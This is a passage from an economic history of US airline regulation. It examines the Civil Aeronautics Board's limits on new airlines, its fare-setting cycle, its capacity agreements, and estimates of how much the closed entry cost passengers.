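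The judgment came on December 8, 1976, twenty months after World had filed. The judges stressed that they had decided only whether the Board could consider the application, and they sent it back to the Board. To get a route, World would still have to prove that the public convenience and necessity required its flights and that it would not neglect its charters.

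## The airlines admitted outside the trunk class

When World Airways applied for a scheduled route in 1975, it already had aircraft, customers and a certificate, but the certificate covered only charters. Most airlines that started after 1938 were in a similar position. The Board let them fly, or had no power to stop them, but each kind of airline had some restriction that kept it from doing what a trunk did.

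### Local service airlines

By 1944 several hundred would-be airlines had applied to fly short routes to small towns. The Board could have added those towns to the trunks' routes. Its examiners noted in favor of this that the trunks had experienced staff and spare aircraft time, and could cover losses on local routes with profits from longer ones. But small towns had very few passengers. In September 1940 the eighteen smallest towns with air service averaged four a day, arrivals and departures combined, according to the examiners' figures in Eads (1972), *The Effect of Regulation on the Cost Performance and Growth Strategies*. Only a very cheap kind of service could survive on that without a large subsidy. The Board thought new companies were more likely to develop one than airlines used to big aircraft and comfortable cabins, and in July 1944 it announced an "experiment" with a new class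 of feeder airlines, later called local service airlines.

The first of these airlines, Essair, began flying in August 1945. It made one round trip a day between Houston and Amarillo in a nine-passenger Lockheed, with four stops on the way. Unusually, the Board preferred newcomers to trunks, even when a trunk offered to keep costs low. National proposed to serve small Florida towns by having the co-pilot sell tickets and load luggage, but the Board gave the routes to a new company, Florida Airways.

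The new airlines' routes usually began and ended in cities that the trunks served. The Board worried that the new airlines would neglect the small towns and compete for the trunks' passengers, so it required every flight to stop at every point on the route. Southwest Airways, a Californian company, could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco, one of the busiest markets in the country, but only by landing at eight places in between, and few people travelling the whole way would have chosen such a flight. The rule also hurt the small towns, as the examiners had warned, because it slowed travel from them to large cities. The examiners had suggested milder restrictions, which the Board ignored.

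The first certificates lasted three years, and the Board based renewals mainly on how much mail pay, most of it subsidy, an airline received for each dollar it earned from customers. Florida Airways received more than seven dollars and lost its certificate in 1949. Essair, by then called Pioneer, earned nearly half its revenue from customers and kept its certificate. Eads argues that this was the wrong test. In March 1948 only 16 percent of Pioneer's passengers were travelling to or from a town that had no other airline. Pioneer received about $99 in mail pay for each such passenger, while Florida Airways received about $50. Florida Airways was closer to what the Board had asked for in 1944.

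After that, a local airline that wanted to survive had good reason to become more like a trunk, and the subsidy system helped it do so. Until 1961 the Board covered each airline's operating costs and interest, and examined the accounts later. It could refuse to pay for waste, but by then the airline had already bought its aircraft, and demanding the money back might have bankrupted it. In 1953 the Board did refuse to pay for the larger aircraft that Pioneer had bought to match its trunk competitors. Pioneer went back to its old DC-3s and soon merged into Continental, one of those competitors. After criticism from Congress and the industry, the Board relented in later cases.

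The Board also tried to reduce the subsidy by giving the local airlines better routes, which it called "route strengthening". It began to relax the rule on stops in 1946, and between 1949 and 1964 it transferred 78 cities from the trunks to the local airlines. Until 1966, however, it rarely let a local airline fly nonstop on a route where a trunk also flew. By 1969 jets were flying 61 percent of the local airlines' seat-miles, but 165 of their cities still produced fewer than twenty passengers a day. Eads suspects that the airlines and the Board kept many such cities because the subsidy depended on support in Congress.

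Eads concludes that the experiment cost taxpayers about $1 billion and mainly created "nine weak trunkline carriers", and that the Board could have had new trunks for little or nothing by letting companies apply directly. This is a little unfair to the Board of 1944, which wanted flights to small towns and would not have got them from a new transcontinental airline. But it is a strong criticism of the later policy, under which the Board paid airlines to grow into the trunk business while letting no one enter it directly.

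### The irregular airlines and coach fares

The irregular airlines started flying without certificates, under an exemption the Board had made before the war for small charter operators. It let a company carry passengers as long as its flights were not regular. Surplus transport aircraft and trained pilots were plentiful after the war, and by mid-1948 the Board had registered 142 irregular airlines with large aircraft, though only 109 were active.

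The irregular airlines mostly sold cheap seats. Until then American airlines had offered a single class of travel, roughly what later passengers would call first class. The irregulars put an extra seat in each row, reduced the legroom and left out the frills. In 1948 some charged as little as $88 to fly between Los Angeles and New York, when the scheduled fare was $143. This was how coach class began, and North American Airlines became its biggest seller among the irregulars. The trunks copied it, with some pressure from the Board, and by 1960 their coach passengers were flying more miles than their first-class passengers.

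In a 1960 report, quoted in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961), a Senate committee credited the irregular airlines with pioneering coach travel. The committee was recommending a bill to keep them in business, so it had reason to praise them. The trunks' own switch to coach is better evidence that the irregular airlines had found something passengers wanted.

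The Board had much more trouble deciding how many scheduled flights these companies could operate. Its chairman, Alan Boyd, described its efforts to the House committee. An investigation that began in 1951 led to a decision in November 1955, which described the irregular airlines as a separate class, now called supplemental. They could fly unlimited charters and sell individual tickets on up to ten flights a month in each direction between any two cities. The Board found that this would not hurt the scheduled airlines, but they went to court to stop it.

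In 1956 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board could exempt the supplemental airlines from needing certificates only if it properly found that certification would unduly burden them, which it had not done. In 1959 the Board gave certificates to 25 of them. The court set these aside in April 1960, partly because the certificates did not name the places served and partly because the Board had applied too loose a test of fitness. The court also ruled that the Board could not issue a certificate limited to ten flights a month, because the Act left airlines free to add flights.

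Congress let the supplemental airlines keep operating under a temporary law while it considered what to do. The Board asked for the power to issue limited certificates, but one of its members, Chan Gurney, wanted to restrict these airlines to charters. He pointed out that fourteen of them had sold no individual tickets in the year to June 1960, and that three companies took 76 percent of the class's non-charter revenue. He also thought the trunks, several of which were losing money, could not withstand more competition.

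Gurney's figures show that few supplemental airlines used their right to sell tickets, but they are much weaker evidence that passengers did not want the service. It was hard to build a scheduled business on ten flights a month, and the Board had shut down North American, which had built one by ignoring the limits. The supplementals also seem to have posed little threat to the trunks. In the year to June 1960, they flew 4.3 percent of US airlines' passenger-miles, mostly for the military.

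Congress limited the supplemental airlines to charters in 1962, after a fatal crash the previous November had damaged their reputation, and gave them two years to end their scheduled flights. Tamm (1966), in the appeals court opinion *American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, described a "protracted and absorbing battle" in which Pan American and all but one of the trunks were still suing the Board over what supplemental airlines could do.

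### The Air Freight Case

The companies that wanted to carry only freight did get certificates, but it took more than three years. Most of the thirteen applicants in the Air Freight Case filed in the spring of 1946. Ailes's *The Position of the Freight Carriers Before the Civil Aeronautics Board*, which presents the freight companies' side, lists 65 days of hearings, some 30,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and a year's study by the examiners. The Board then heard oral argument, reopened the hearing for more evidence, heard argument again, issued a tentative decision and heard argument a third time. It issued its final decision on August 2, 1949.

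Unlike most applicants, these companies could carry freight under contract while they waited, and they changed the business before the Board had ruled on whether the public needed them. In 1945 the scheduled airlines reported 1.2 million ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). American's rates averaged about 35 cents a ton-mile. Slick Airways, one of the applicants, started in March 1946 at 18 cents and soon cut its rate to 14. The applicants carried an estimated 27 million ton-miles that year, and the passenger airlines, now competing for the business, carried 14 million. By 1948 the passenger airlines' total had risen to about 70 million, against 46 million for the freight companies. Ailes took this as proof that the newcomers had enlarged the market for everybody. Freight would probably have grown after the war anyway, but a witness from the Department of Agriculture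 also thought that both the traffic and the rate cuts would have been much smaller without the newcomers.

Few of the newcomers lasted long enough to benefit. The passenger airlines cut their freight rates so deeply that the freight companies asked the Board to set a minimum, which it did in June 1948. Ten of the applicants had been flying in 1946, but only three or four freight companies were active throughout 1948. Ailes blamed the decline on both the rate war and the length of the proceedings.

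The Board finally chose four companies: Slick, Flying Tiger, U.S. Airlines and a small Texan operator called Airnews. Their certificates lasted five years and covered freight only. The Board reasoned that a company without passengers or a mail subsidy would have to work hard at developing freight, much as it had hoped feeder airlines would work hard at serving small towns. Because the four could not carry passengers, they also posed no threat to the trunks' passenger business, which in 1948 still brought in more than nine-tenths of the trunks' non-mail revenue.

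### Commuter and intrastate airlines

Commuter airlines could enter the industry most easily. From 1952 the Board exempted operators of small aircraft from nearly all its economic rules, and in 1972 it raised the size limit to 30 seats and a payload of 7,500 pounds. Within that limit, a company could start or stop flying to any city and charge any fare, but it had to register with the Board, carry insurance and report some traffic figures. By January 1975 commuter airlines had replaced larger airlines, nearly always local service airlines, at 49 places with too few passengers for bigger aircraft.

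The limit hurt successful companies most. Federal Express carried parcels under the commuter exemption, flying them all to Memphis at night and out again from there. John Barnum, the deputy secretary of transportation, described its growth in the House Committee on Public Works and Transportation's *To Broaden the Power of the Civil Aeronautics Board to Grant Relief* (1976). In about four years it had gone from serving fewer than two dozen communities to more than 75 airports, and its revenue had reached about $100 million a year. By then it was sending more than one small aircraft a night to many cities, when a single larger one would have saved fuel and money. The Board refused to allow larger aircraft, partly because it believed it had no power to extend the exemption that far. Federal Express could still apply for a certificate, but that meant accepting the delay and restrictions it had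 so far avoided.

Intrastate airlines could use aircraft of any size, but they could not cross a state line. Flying within one state was workable in California or Texas, where large cities lay a convenient flight apart, but of little use in most other states. State governments could also add their own rules. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, treats 1965 as the last year in which California's airlines were relatively unregulated. The intrastate airlines' low fares attracted much attention, but the companies were small. In early 1975 Pacific Southwest Airlines, the largest, served eleven airports, and Southwest Airlines of Texas served four. Western, the trunk with the fewest destinations at the end of 1972, served 37 cities.

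### Did this count as entry?

The Board's defenders said that critics looked only at the trunks. Rasenberger (1975), in *Deregulation and Local Airline Service*, counted more than fifty new domestic airlines since 1938, including over twenty local service airlines, eight all-cargo airlines and 25 large irregulars. His count is lower than Ascik's 86, but he breaks it down by type. Rasenberger was a lawyer who had helped prepare the local service airlines' case against deregulation. He argued that the Board had deliberately chosen specialists over more trunks because specialists had an incentive to develop services that the trunks had neglected. He acknowledged one "important exception" to the Board's practice of not certificating new trunks: Trans Caribbean Airways, which received a scheduled route to Puerto Rico in 1957. However, this overseas route did not give the company a place on the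 main routes within the continental United States.

The count includes every airline the Board admitted, whether or not it survived. The 25 irregulars, for example, were down to 13 supplemental airlines in the 1960s, and several of those were gone by the mid-1970s. The table shows how much was left of each class shortly before deregulation, and what separated it from the trunks. The passenger numbers come from *Why the Federal Airline Subsidy Program Needs Revision* (1977), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress.

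| Class | Main restriction | Scale in the mid-1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk, with Pan American | Routes named in the certificate | 160 million passengers in 1976 |
| Local service | Regional routes, with the Board's limits on stops and nonstop flights | 38 million passengers in 1976 |
| Commuter | Aircraft of 30 seats or fewer | 7 million passengers in the year to June 1976 |
| Intrastate | Flights within one state | Seven airlines in March 1977 |
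| Supplemental | Charters only | Fewer than thirteen airlines |
| All-cargo | No passengers | Two airlines flying domestically in 1976 |

The local service airlines carried nearly a fifth of the passengers in the first three rows. But because their flights were short, they accounted for at most a tenth of domestic air travel by distance. They also still needed federal subsidies, receiving $68 million in fiscal 1976.

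Rasenberger was right that the Board had not closed the whole industry. New companies made coach travel and air freight into large businesses, and they served thousands of people in small towns who would otherwise have had no flights. His argument is much weaker for the main routes, where most people flew. *U.S. Airline Deregulation* (Ellison, 1981) noted that the Board did not allow charter and cargo airlines to offer scheduled passenger service. A commuter airline could fly between New York and Chicago, but only with aircraft far too small to compete with a trunk's jets. An intrastate airline could not fly that route at all. So a trunk could overcharge on a busy interstate route with little risk that any of these companies would undercut it.

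The local service airlines are the strongest counterexample to the critics' argument. Allegheny, the largest, no longer needed a subsidy and ranked sixth among all domestic airlines by number of passengers. After 1966 a local airline could win the right to fly nonstop against a trunk, so by the 1970s some airlines outside the original group could compete with it directly. But getting to that point had taken more than twenty years and a great deal of public money, and the airlines still needed the Board's approval for each route.

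By then the local service airlines also had something to lose from newcomers. Jordan found that the Board protected both them and the trunks from entry. When the Ford administration proposed in 1975 to open the industry, eight local service airlines filed comments against the proposal.

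## What closed entry did to fares and costs

An industry with fast-growing demand and hardly any new competitors ought to have made a great deal of money. The trunks mostly did not. The economist Lucile Sheppard Keyes (1971), in *Book Reviews*, put their average return on domestic operations from 1947 to 1970 at about 7 percent a year. The Board had aimed for 10.5 percent since 1960, but the trunks had reached that only twice. In the first half of the 1970s they earned about 3 percent on their shareholders' equity, according to Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?*

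Critics who thought passengers were paying too much had to explain why the airlines were not making large profits. They argued that high fares had pushed up costs.

### The fare and service cycle

In Levine's account, the Board tried to set fares high enough for the less efficient airlines to survive, and airlines on the same route charged much the same. An airline with lower costs could not undercut its rivals, so it spent the savings on attracting passengers in other ways, mainly with more flights and roomier seats. Passengers picked the airline with the most convenient departure and the most legroom, so the weaker airlines had to match this service, which raised their cost per passenger. They then asked the Board for higher fares, and the Board agreed because they were earning less than it thought adequate. At the new fares, the stronger airlines could afford even more flights.

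The cycle depends on the breakeven load factor, the share of its seats that an airline must fill to cover its costs. The breakeven load factor equals the cost per seat-mile divided by the revenue per passenger-mile. In a hypothetical example, an airline that spends 6 cents to fly one seat one mile breaks even with 50 percent of its seats full if the fare is 12 cents a mile, but has to fill 75 percent if the fare is 8 cents.

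Now suppose a weaker airline on the same route has costs of 7 cents. At the 12-cent fare it must fill 58 percent of its seats to break even, so if both airlines are 55 percent full, the stronger one makes money and the weaker one loses it. The Board raises the fare to 14 cents to help. The weaker airline now breaks even at 50 percent, but the stronger one breaks even at 43 percent and can add flights until its aircraft are well under half full. If those flights attract some of the weaker airline's passengers, it will soon need another increase.

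Fares could rise only until a further increase would lose more revenue than it brought in. In good years the airlines could also reach an uneasy truce, with the efficient ones making large profits and the others getting by. But when traffic fell, the efficient airlines used their idle aircraft to take passengers from the rest. Levine combined several earlier accounts into this one and did not test it as a whole.

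When costs fell, the less efficient airlines opposed fare cuts that the others could afford, so passengers gained less from new technology than they might have. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation Is Working* gives the example of the 1960s, when the trunks were rapidly switching to jets and the Board's procedures limited how much of the saving they could pass on to passengers.

Closed entry was only one cause of the cycle, which also depended on the 1938 Act giving the Board control of fares while leaving airlines free to add flights. But a newcomer with fuller aircraft and lower fares could have broken the cycle, if the Board had let one in and let it set its own fares. Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) gives a rough estimate of what such an airline might have earned. Levine was a lawyer at the Board around the time World Airways first proposed flights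 across the country for $79. He and an airline economist calculated that World would have made 30 to 40 percent on its investment with two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. Their forecast could not be checked because World was not allowed to offer the flights. By 1976 the ordinary fare was $174, nearly twice what World was then offering to charge.

### How empty the aircraft were

The trunks reported load factors of 50 to 55 percent for most of the decade before 1976. Levine thought even these figures overstated how much of their capacity the airlines used, because they had installed so few seats. A DC-10 typically had about 250 seats in the United States, although its makers had designed it for about 350. An airline that sold 125 tickets would report the aircraft as half full, but those passengers would have filled only 36 percent of 350 seats.

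Levine did the same calculation for the whole trunk fleet for the year to August 1975. He counted the aircraft of each type, estimated how many hours they flew and gave each type the number of seats he thought it would have had without regulation, which was still fewer than the safety rules allowed. This lowered the load factor from the reported 53 percent to 39 percent. Levine called his method crude, and the result depends on his judgment about seating. But a modest error would still leave the load factor well below the 65 to 80 percent he expected of unregulated airlines.

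### Agreements to cut flights

In the early 1970s the Board tried to stop airlines from charging passengers for so many empty seats. Whitney's *Environmental Benefits of Reducing Excess Air Transport Capacity* (1974) describes two of the rules that came out of the Board's large review of fare policy, the Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation. One set a standard number of seats for each type of aircraft. The other set a standard load factor, at first 52.5 percent and later 55 percent. When the Board calculated how much revenue the airlines needed, it would ignore the extra cost of flying aircraft emptier than that standard.

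Suppose a flight costs $5,500 and has 100 standard seats. Under the 55 percent rule, the Board would divide the cost among 55 passengers and allow a fare of $100. If only 50 people were on board, the airline would lose $500 and could not recover it by asking for a higher fare. The rule weakened the link between empty seats and fare increases.

However, an airline had good reason to run the extra flights. Robert Timm, a member of the Board who later became its chairman, argued in 1972 that the airline with the most flights on a route usually got a larger share of the passengers than of the flights. If it cut flights alone, most of the passengers on those flights went to its competitors. When wide-body jets arrived, airlines could have run fewer, larger flights, but in 28 of the 34 leading markets where they introduced the jets, they replaced the old flights one for one.

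The Board had already started letting airlines cut flights together. In August 1971 it approved an agreement between American, TWA and United covering four long routes: New York to Los Angeles, New York to San Francisco, Chicago to San Francisco and Washington to Los Angeles. In early 1971 load factors on these routes had been between 26 and 36 percent. The airlines aimed for 50 percent in the quieter months and 60 percent in summer. They reduced off-season service between New York and San Francisco from 143 weekly round trips to 89.

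The agreement worked well for the airlines. TWA lost $18 million on these routes in the six months to March 1971, but made $4.8 million in the same months a year later. Its load factor rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for airlines on similar routes without an agreement. The Board calculated that the agreement eliminated 12,600 flights and saved 120 million gallons of fuel in its first year. In June 1972 the Board approved another agreement, between American, Eastern and Pan American, for flights between New York and San Juan.

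Some of the seats were empty because traffic on the four long routes had fallen by 9 percent in a year, just as the airlines were taking delivery of large new jets. At first the Board treated the agreements as an exception for a bad period, and two of its five members dissented. By April 1973 the Board had decided that excess capacity was a "chronic and persistent" problem, and said it might suggest routes for further agreements. Both agreements expired that month, and in July the Board opened an investigation into whether such agreements should have a permanent role.

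The Department of Justice preferred to let fares bring the number of seats into line with demand, but the Board thought this would take too long. Under the department's approach, passengers would have paid less, and airlines would have had to fill more of their seats to break even at the lower fares. The agreements gave passengers fewer flights without requiring airlines to reduce fares.

### Mergers as a rescue

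If higher fares and better routes did not save a failing airline, the Board could let a stronger one buy it. The Board did this often enough that, Levine argued, investors in the trunks faced relatively little risk of losing their capital. Earnings varied widely, but the companies rarely went bankrupt.

Keyes pointed out that the buyers in these mergers were paying for the failing airline's certificates, which were valuable only because regulations protected them. Some of that money could go to shareholders and creditors who might have lost everything in an ordinary bankruptcy.

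In California, by contrast, fourteen of the sixteen intrastate airlines that operated between 1946 and 1965 had stopped flying by the end of the period, none of them through a merger. Shutting down was harder on owners and staff than merging, but new companies could replace the ones that closed, at least until California tightened its own controls on entry in 1965. When a trunk disappeared, no new airline took its place, so passengers had one fewer to choose from.

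### Where the money went

Much of the money from high fares paid for aircraft the airlines would not otherwise have needed. Jordan estimated that if load factors had been a quarter higher, the trunks could have carried the same passengers with 80 percent of their fleet, or $9.8 billion worth of aircraft instead of $12.25 billion. He also assumed they could have kept each aircraft for 17.5 years instead of 14, because California's airlines got more use out of old aircraft. Replacing the fleet would then have cost about $560 million a year instead of $875 million, a saving of roughly $1.90 per passenger. This saving excludes fuel, crews and maintenance for the flights the airlines could have dropped.

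Aircraft makers gained from the extra orders, and they also sold some models that might not have existed if airlines had competed on price. Levine's example was the DC-7, which cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than the DC-6B but could cross the country nonstop. American ordered the Convair 990 because it was meant to be 50 miles an hour faster than its competitors, although it too was more expensive to run. If Levine's seating estimates were right, the trunks could have carried 78 percent more traffic at a 70 percent load factor before needing new aircraft.

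Employees also benefited, especially pilots. An airline could agree to a large pay rise and recover the cost through higher fares, without fear of being undercut by a newcomer with cheaper labour. Strikes were more effective because other airlines needed permission to take over the routes. During a strike at United in December 1975, the Board made only a few small exceptions, such as letting Pan American carry passengers on one daily round trip between New York and San Francisco for six days.

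It is hard to say how much of this went into higher wages. Labour made up 45.7 percent of the trunks' operating costs in 1973. For most of 1974, it made up about 26 percent of costs at Air California, an intrastate airline, and 28 percent at Southwest. Jordan acknowledged that these were young companies whose staff had little seniority. The intrastate airlines also seem to have needed fewer people. In 1965 Pacific Southwest produced 1.27 million seat-miles per employee, compared with 603,000 for the trunks. According to Levine, some intrastate airlines paid as much as the trunks or more, so labour's larger share of the trunks' costs is not good evidence that each employee earned more.

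The Board's protection made loans to airlines safer. Lenders normally expect a company's shareholders to put up enough money to absorb its losses. Because the Board supported weak airlines with fares, routes and mergers, lenders were willing to provide more of the money themselves, sometimes with only the airline's prospects and certificates as security. Some cities also built expensive airports because they could rely on airlines to guarantee the debt. Levine thought the new Dallas-Fort Worth airport was the most striking example.

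The rest went to passengers as empty seats beside them, better meals and more departures. Some, particularly business travellers, would have paid for these anyway. But Levine noted that many others joined clubs they had no interest in just to qualify for a cheap charter flight to Europe, and then put up with inconvenient airports. Under the Board's fares, people travelling within the United States often could not choose a cheaper, less convenient flight.

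### Fares in California and Texas

Economists could compare the Board's system with the intrastate airlines. In a 1965 Yale Law Journal article, Levine used California to ask whether air travel needed to be regulated at all. Many people flew between California's big cities, and the state had mostly left entry open. In 1976 Levine compared intrastate fares with the fares the Board had set for the same routes.

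| Route, early 1976 | Intrastate fare | Board fare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles-San Francisco | $22.50 | $44 | 49% lower |
| Dallas-San Antonio, working hours | $25 | $37 | 32% lower |
| Dallas-San Antonio, nights and weekends | $15 | $37 | 59% lower |

The first row shows the fare on Pacific Southwest's main route, and the other two show Southwest's fares. The $44 fare applied to people who bought their ticket outside California. The Board's fare from Boston to Washington, only slightly farther than Los Angeles to San Francisco, was $51.

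Some of these fares were regulated. *California v. Civil Aeronautics Board* explains that California's regulators set intrastate fares, while Texas left them to competition. Pacific Southwest also thought its fares were too low, and California Public Utilities Commission (1975) considered the airline's request for an increase of about 16 percent. But even adding another 16 percent to the $22.50 fare would have brought it to about $26, still 41 percent less than the Board's fare.

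Some of Pacific Southwest's troubles came from behaving more like a trunk. It had bought large Lockheed L-1011 jets and expanded into hotels and car rentals. California Public Utilities Commission (1976) quoted a warning that the airline might lose $16 million in deposits on undelivered L-1011s, and that its management seemed to be abandoning the approach that had made it successful. So its finances in the mid-1970s are a poor guide to whether a simple low-fare airline could make money.

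The most detailed comparison was Jordan's 1970 book, *Airline Regulation in America*. It covered California's airlines from 1946 to 1965 and compared them with airlines that the Board regulated. For late 1965, Jordan estimated that coach fares on the main California routes were 32 to 47 percent lower than they would have been under the Board's policies. Reason's *Trends* (1973) described this as a comparison with routes in the north-east and noted that it used a rather small number of cases. (The percentages depend on which fare comes first. A fare 47 percent below the Board's is the same as a Board fare 89 percent above it.)

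The California airlines kept their costs down mainly by putting more seats in each aircraft and filling a larger share of them. Their load factor averaged 71.2 percent from 1954 to 1965, compared with 59.1 percent for the trunks' coach service. From 1949 to 1953, however, the trunks filled 73.9 percent of their coach seats and the California airlines 69.8 percent, though the trunks then offered very little coach service and mostly on long routes.

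Fourteen of the sixteen California airlines failed, which could mean that their fares were too low to last. Jordan replied that two had survived while charging those fares, and that some of the others had closed for reasons unrelated to their business. This is a fair answer to the claim that low fares could not work, but it leaves much of the case resting on very few successful companies, above all Pacific Southwest.

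### The national estimates

To estimate fares outside California, economists had to work out what it would cost an efficient airline to fly other routes. In *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, Keeler (1972) built a model from the trunks' costs but changed the assumptions about how they operated. Airlines in the model filled 60 percent of their seats, used all-coach cabins and flew some of the most efficient aircraft for each distance. Keeler then calculated the lowest fare that would cover their costs and a 12 percent pre-tax return on capital.

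Keeler used a model to estimate fares on 30 busy routes and found that actual fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent higher than his estimates. The excess tended to be larger on longer routes. A rough update put it at 48 to 84 percent for 1972. The model also predicted fares on the California intrastate routes quite accurately, although there were only a few of these routes to test it on.

A Senate subcommittee asked the GAO to check Keeler's work and extend it to the whole country. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) made several changes that favoured the Board. It used average fares after discounts instead of published ones, included first-class seats and allowed for meals on longer flights. It also replaced much of Keeler's cost model with the Board's and added routes with less traffic. It estimated how much less passengers would have paid each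 year from 1969 to 1974.

Excess fares came to an estimated $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Fares were 52 percent too high in 1969 but only 22 percent too high in 1974. The Board's stricter fare rules probably helped, and the Board estimated that they saved passengers about $750 million in 1975. In dollars, the excess fell much less, from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion, because total spending on air travel had grown.

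The GAO also tested how much its results depended on each assumption:

| Assumption | Estimated saving per year, 1969-74 |
|---|---|
| GAO's main estimate | $1.4-1.8 billion |
| Trunks' actual coach load factors | $1.1-1.5 billion |
| 72% load factor, as at Pacific Southwest in 1960-65 | $1.9-2.4 billion |
| Trunks' actual seating | $0.5-1.5 billion |
| Lowest number of hours that trunks used their aircraft | $1.3-1.7 billion |
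| 18% return before tax | $1.0-1.5 billion |

The estimated saving depended most on seating. If passengers had insisted on as much room as the trunks gave them, it would have been as little as $500 million in one of these years. The assumed return on capital also made a substantial difference. The GAO used 10.5 percent before tax, based on the average for all American corporations, but the Board thought airlines needed the equivalent of 15 to 20 percent because they were riskier. Even under the less favourable assumptions, passengers would have saved a good deal of money.

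These figures overstate passengers' losses from regulation in one respect, because they do not subtract the value of the legroom and convenient flights that passengers would have lost without it. The main estimate also understates the losses by leaving out people who would have flown if tickets had been cheaper. When the GAO included them, assuming that a 1 percent fare cut would increase traffic by about 1.3 percent, the estimated benefit rose to between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion a year. The estimates cover the Board's control of both fares and routes, so they do not show the cost of closed entry alone.

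### Weather, traffic and connecting flights

Weather can explain only a little of the difference in fares, although California and Texas have milder winters than the north-east and airlines there presumably spent less on delays and ice. In 1976 a ticket from Boston to Washington cost $28.50 more than an intrastate ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The Board's fare for the California route was $21.50 higher than the intrastate fare, even though the aircraft flew through the same weather. That leaves only $7, or a quarter of the total, for weather and all other differences between the two routes, and part of that was due to the longer distance from Boston to Washington.

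The Board set fares mainly by distance, so its California fare could have included part of the cost of bad weather elsewhere. Keeler's and the GAO's estimates deal with this better because they started with what the trunks spent nationwide. Keeler and the GAO didn't measure the effect of weather separately, but they also didn't assume that airlines everywhere could have California's weather costs. Bad weather might also have kept aircraft on the ground, but assuming that airlines used their aircraft for as few hours as the trunks did in their worst year reduces the GAO's estimate by only about $100 million.

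American Airlines claimed to be losing money on its routes in the north-east, even at the Board's fares. Levine was sceptical, because American ran many flights a day there and had neither cut them back nor asked to drop the routes.

Traffic density is a more serious objection. Airlines can fill their aircraft more easily on busy routes, and Los Angeles to San Francisco was the busiest in the world. According to TIME's *Santa Goes to War*, more than 1.8 million people flew it in 1963. But New York to Boston, the second busiest, had only about 250,000 fewer passengers, so density cannot explain a fare difference of nearly half between California and the busiest routes in the north-east. California's low fares probably also created some of its traffic. Jordan compared the trunks with the intrastate airlines on the same three California routes and found that the intrastate airlines filled more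 seats because they matched their schedules more closely to demand.

The objection is stronger on quieter routes. Keeler himself warned that airlines might not be able to fill 60 percent of their seats on them, and that applying his method there could exaggerate the savings. When the GAO tested its estimate using the load factors that the trunks actually achieved, the estimate fell by about $300 million a year. So even if thin traffic were the only reason for the trunks' emptier aircraft, it would explain only about a fifth of the national estimate.

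Finally, the trunks ran large networks with connecting flights, which required more ticket offices, more complicated schedules and several types of aircraft. Jordan accepted that this was partly why the trunks needed so many more employees. No study separated the cost of connections from the rest, but a GAO estimate helps set an upper limit. The Board's cost model overstated the cost of short flights by intrastate airlines, and a model that fitted them better would have increased the estimated savings by $325 million to $925 million a year, or between about a fifth and a little over a third of the resulting total. Connecting service probably explains less than this, because the difference also includes any inefficiency in how the trunks ran their short flights.

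Eads raised a related problem in comments on the GAO's draft. Airlines planned their flights as a network, and a half-empty flight could be worth running if it fed passengers to a more profitable one. Adding up savings route by route could therefore make some useful flights look wasteful. The GAO had no good way to model this and agreed with Eads that its results should be used only as a rough guide to the size of the savings.

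## Why the Board kept entry closed

The trunks charged high fares for decades and earned little from them, so it is unclear who gained from the closed market. Writers on the Board have given five main explanations: that it was obeying Congress, working for the airlines, using profitable routes to pay for thin ones, balancing several groups at once, or simply holding hearings that favoured companies already in the business. Most of the familiar facts, including the refusals themselves, fit more than one of these. The more useful evidence concerns points where they differ, such as who would have made money and whether the Board would ever have changed course.

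### Ruinous competition

Congress had told the Board to develop the industry, keep it financially sound and allow only as much competition as those goals required. This mandate reflected a fear that airlines would ruin one another if left unregulated. In 1937 Edgar Gorrell of the Air Transport Association testified that investors had lost half of the $125 million they had put into airlines over a dozen years. According to *Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines*, the industry blamed its troubles mainly on excessive competition.

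Suppose two airlines each fly one aircraft a day between two cities, each flight costs $1,000, and 20 people want to travel. At $100 a ticket, each airline carries ten people and breaks even. If one cuts its fare to $80 and wins five of the other's passengers, it takes in $1,200. Its rival has to match the fare, and then each carries ten people again and loses $200 a day. Normally one would give up and the other would recover. But Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, suggests that Congress saw companies still trying to enter an unprofitable business and concluded that over-optimistic owners would go on wasting money that could have extended the airline system.

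Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill in the Senate, used United's existing route between Chicago and Salt Lake City to explain how the new agency should treat a competitor. If another airline wanted to fly the route, the agency could license it after a full hearing if there was enough demand for both, but should refuse if both would fail. McCarran wanted the pioneering airlines to have an advantage, but he denied that the bill would leave any line "frozen" in place.

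Under McCarran's rule, the Board would have refused newcomers while traffic was thin and let them in as it grew. The Board reasoned this way to some extent. Vietor (1990), in *Contrived Competition*, cites a 1947 case in which an examiner distinguished "cut-throat" competition, against an airline fighting to survive, from a "constructive" kind that would attract traffic and reduce costs. Rasenberger described the domestic routes of 1938 as a series of adjoining monopolies. The share of trunk traffic without competition then fell steadily.

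But when the Board added a competitor, it nearly always chose another trunk. Fear of ruinous competition does not explain this well, since a third airline takes as many passengers from the first two whether it is old or new. The Board could answer that a good route might save a weak trunk, while a newcomer would be one more company to worry about. That reason should have mattered less as the industry grew. By Jordan's figures, certificated airlines carried 28 times as much traffic in 1974 as in 1946. Over the same years the number of trunks fell from sixteen to ten. At least one newcomer ought to have qualified under McCarran's rule.

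Critics doubted that ruinous competition was a serious danger. In a 1976 lecture Levine pointed out that supermarkets and car rental firms competed freely without all going bankrupt. Airlines could move their aircraft to better routes more easily than a shop could relocate. If one airline drove out the rest and raised its fares, others could come back in. The biggest airlines had no overwhelming cost advantage, as Continental and Braniff had lower costs than American and TWA.

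California's experience supports the critics, because people could still fly cheaply between its cities even though most of its intrastate airlines failed. It is weaker evidence about 1938, when airlines were young and the Depression had ruined firms in many industries. By 1981 Levine thought Congress had probably made an honest mistake. Truck regulation, the obvious model, was too recent for anyone to know its long-term effects. An honest mistake is a good explanation of the law, but a poor explanation of why the Board went on refusing new airlines for another thirty years.

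### Protection for the airlines

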